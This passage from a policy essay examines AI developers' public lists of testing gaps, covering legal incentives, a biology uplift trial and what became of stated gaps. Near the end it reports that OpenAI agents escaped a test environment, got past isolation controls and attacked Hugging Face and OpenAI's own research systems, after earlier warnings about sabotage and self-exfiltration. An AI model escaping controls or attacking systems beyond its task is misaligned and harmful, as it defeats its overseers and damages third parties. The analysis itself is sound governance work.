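A developer could use its gap list mainly to protect itself. Suppose a Portuguese company loses money when somebody hijacks Heron 2 through an email, and the developer replies that it had listed other languages as untested. That defense has some merit if the customer could easily have added its own checks, but much less if the developer knew that most customers wouldn't read the list. It doesn't apply to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests.

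Lists can also become a formality. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. LawAI finds the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic "high-level and general", particularly OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts them, other companies will have little reason to write more. A requirement to "describe material limitations in testing" could likewise produce a paragraph that fits any model. Requiring a row for each risk, with a reason and a date, would make that harder.

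The most serious objection is that a list could lead to less testing. A bad result can force a developer to add safeguards and may be used as evidence in a lawsuit, while a developer that skips the test only has to add a line to a table. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of showing that Heron needs a safeguard that would cost $10 million in lost sales. Running the test would cost the developer $2.2 million on average, and writing "not tested" would cost almost nothing.

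The answer is to treat an important gap like a bad result until someone runs the missing test and it finds no problem. If Heron must have the $10 million safeguard until then, skipping the test costs $10 million and running it costs $2.2 million on average. OpenAI's policy follows this approach by treating a model as High when the company can't rule out that rating. A release committee could apply the same rule to every gap the developer rates as high importance, though the developer would then be tempted to give fewer gaps that rating.

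With such a rule, a public list does more good than harm. Even without one, a dated list gives outsiders something to check, as the missing risk tiers did for the Midas Project. Developers can already use vague caveats to deflect criticism, and a list of specific tests and dates at least makes that harder.

### What became of some stated gaps

Developers do close some gaps. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities within weeks, but it had a strong reason to hurry because those doubts were delaying a major product.

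Outside researchers helped fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence about biology risk. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it rated the model High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) later reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI called this compelling evidence that GPT-5 had not reached the High level. It then used the result to rate a newer small model, GPT-5.4 mini, below High.

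That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The two percentages represent about four people and five people. A broader estimate from the same trial put the benefit of AI at 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled novices' success. GPT-5 also became available only partway through the trial. OpenAI published these figures and several of the trial's limitations, so readers can disagree with its decision. That is a clear benefit of stating the original uncertainty, even though the new test let OpenAI relax a rating instead of tightening one.

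Other gaps remain open. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak because, according to the model's card, the version it received from OpenAI had a configuration problem. OpenAI promises in the card to continue cooperating but gives no date for another attempt.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains the closest known case of a developer stating a gap before real harm occurred. In February, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills, long-range autonomy and bad intentions could plausibly sabotage its research or copy itself out of the company. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't measure the autonomy well and its internal monitoring worked too late to prevent harm. The GPT-5.4 card repeated the warning in March and again relied on proxy tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California's complaint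 says that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, without being told to target Hugging Face. It doesn't connect this to the February warning, and the link is only partial. The July attack involved newer models with their safeguards deliberately reduced, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring one of them at all. A better autonomy test in the spring might not have prevented the attack, though it quite possibly would have been prevented if every internal model had been covered by monitoring that could stop an agent during a task.

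OpenAI had published the weakness five months before the attack, and the Midas Project had complained about it within days. But the Midas Project had no power to order a fix, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was looking into the matter. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have required better internal monitoring as a condition of releasing either model, but it isn't public whether it did.
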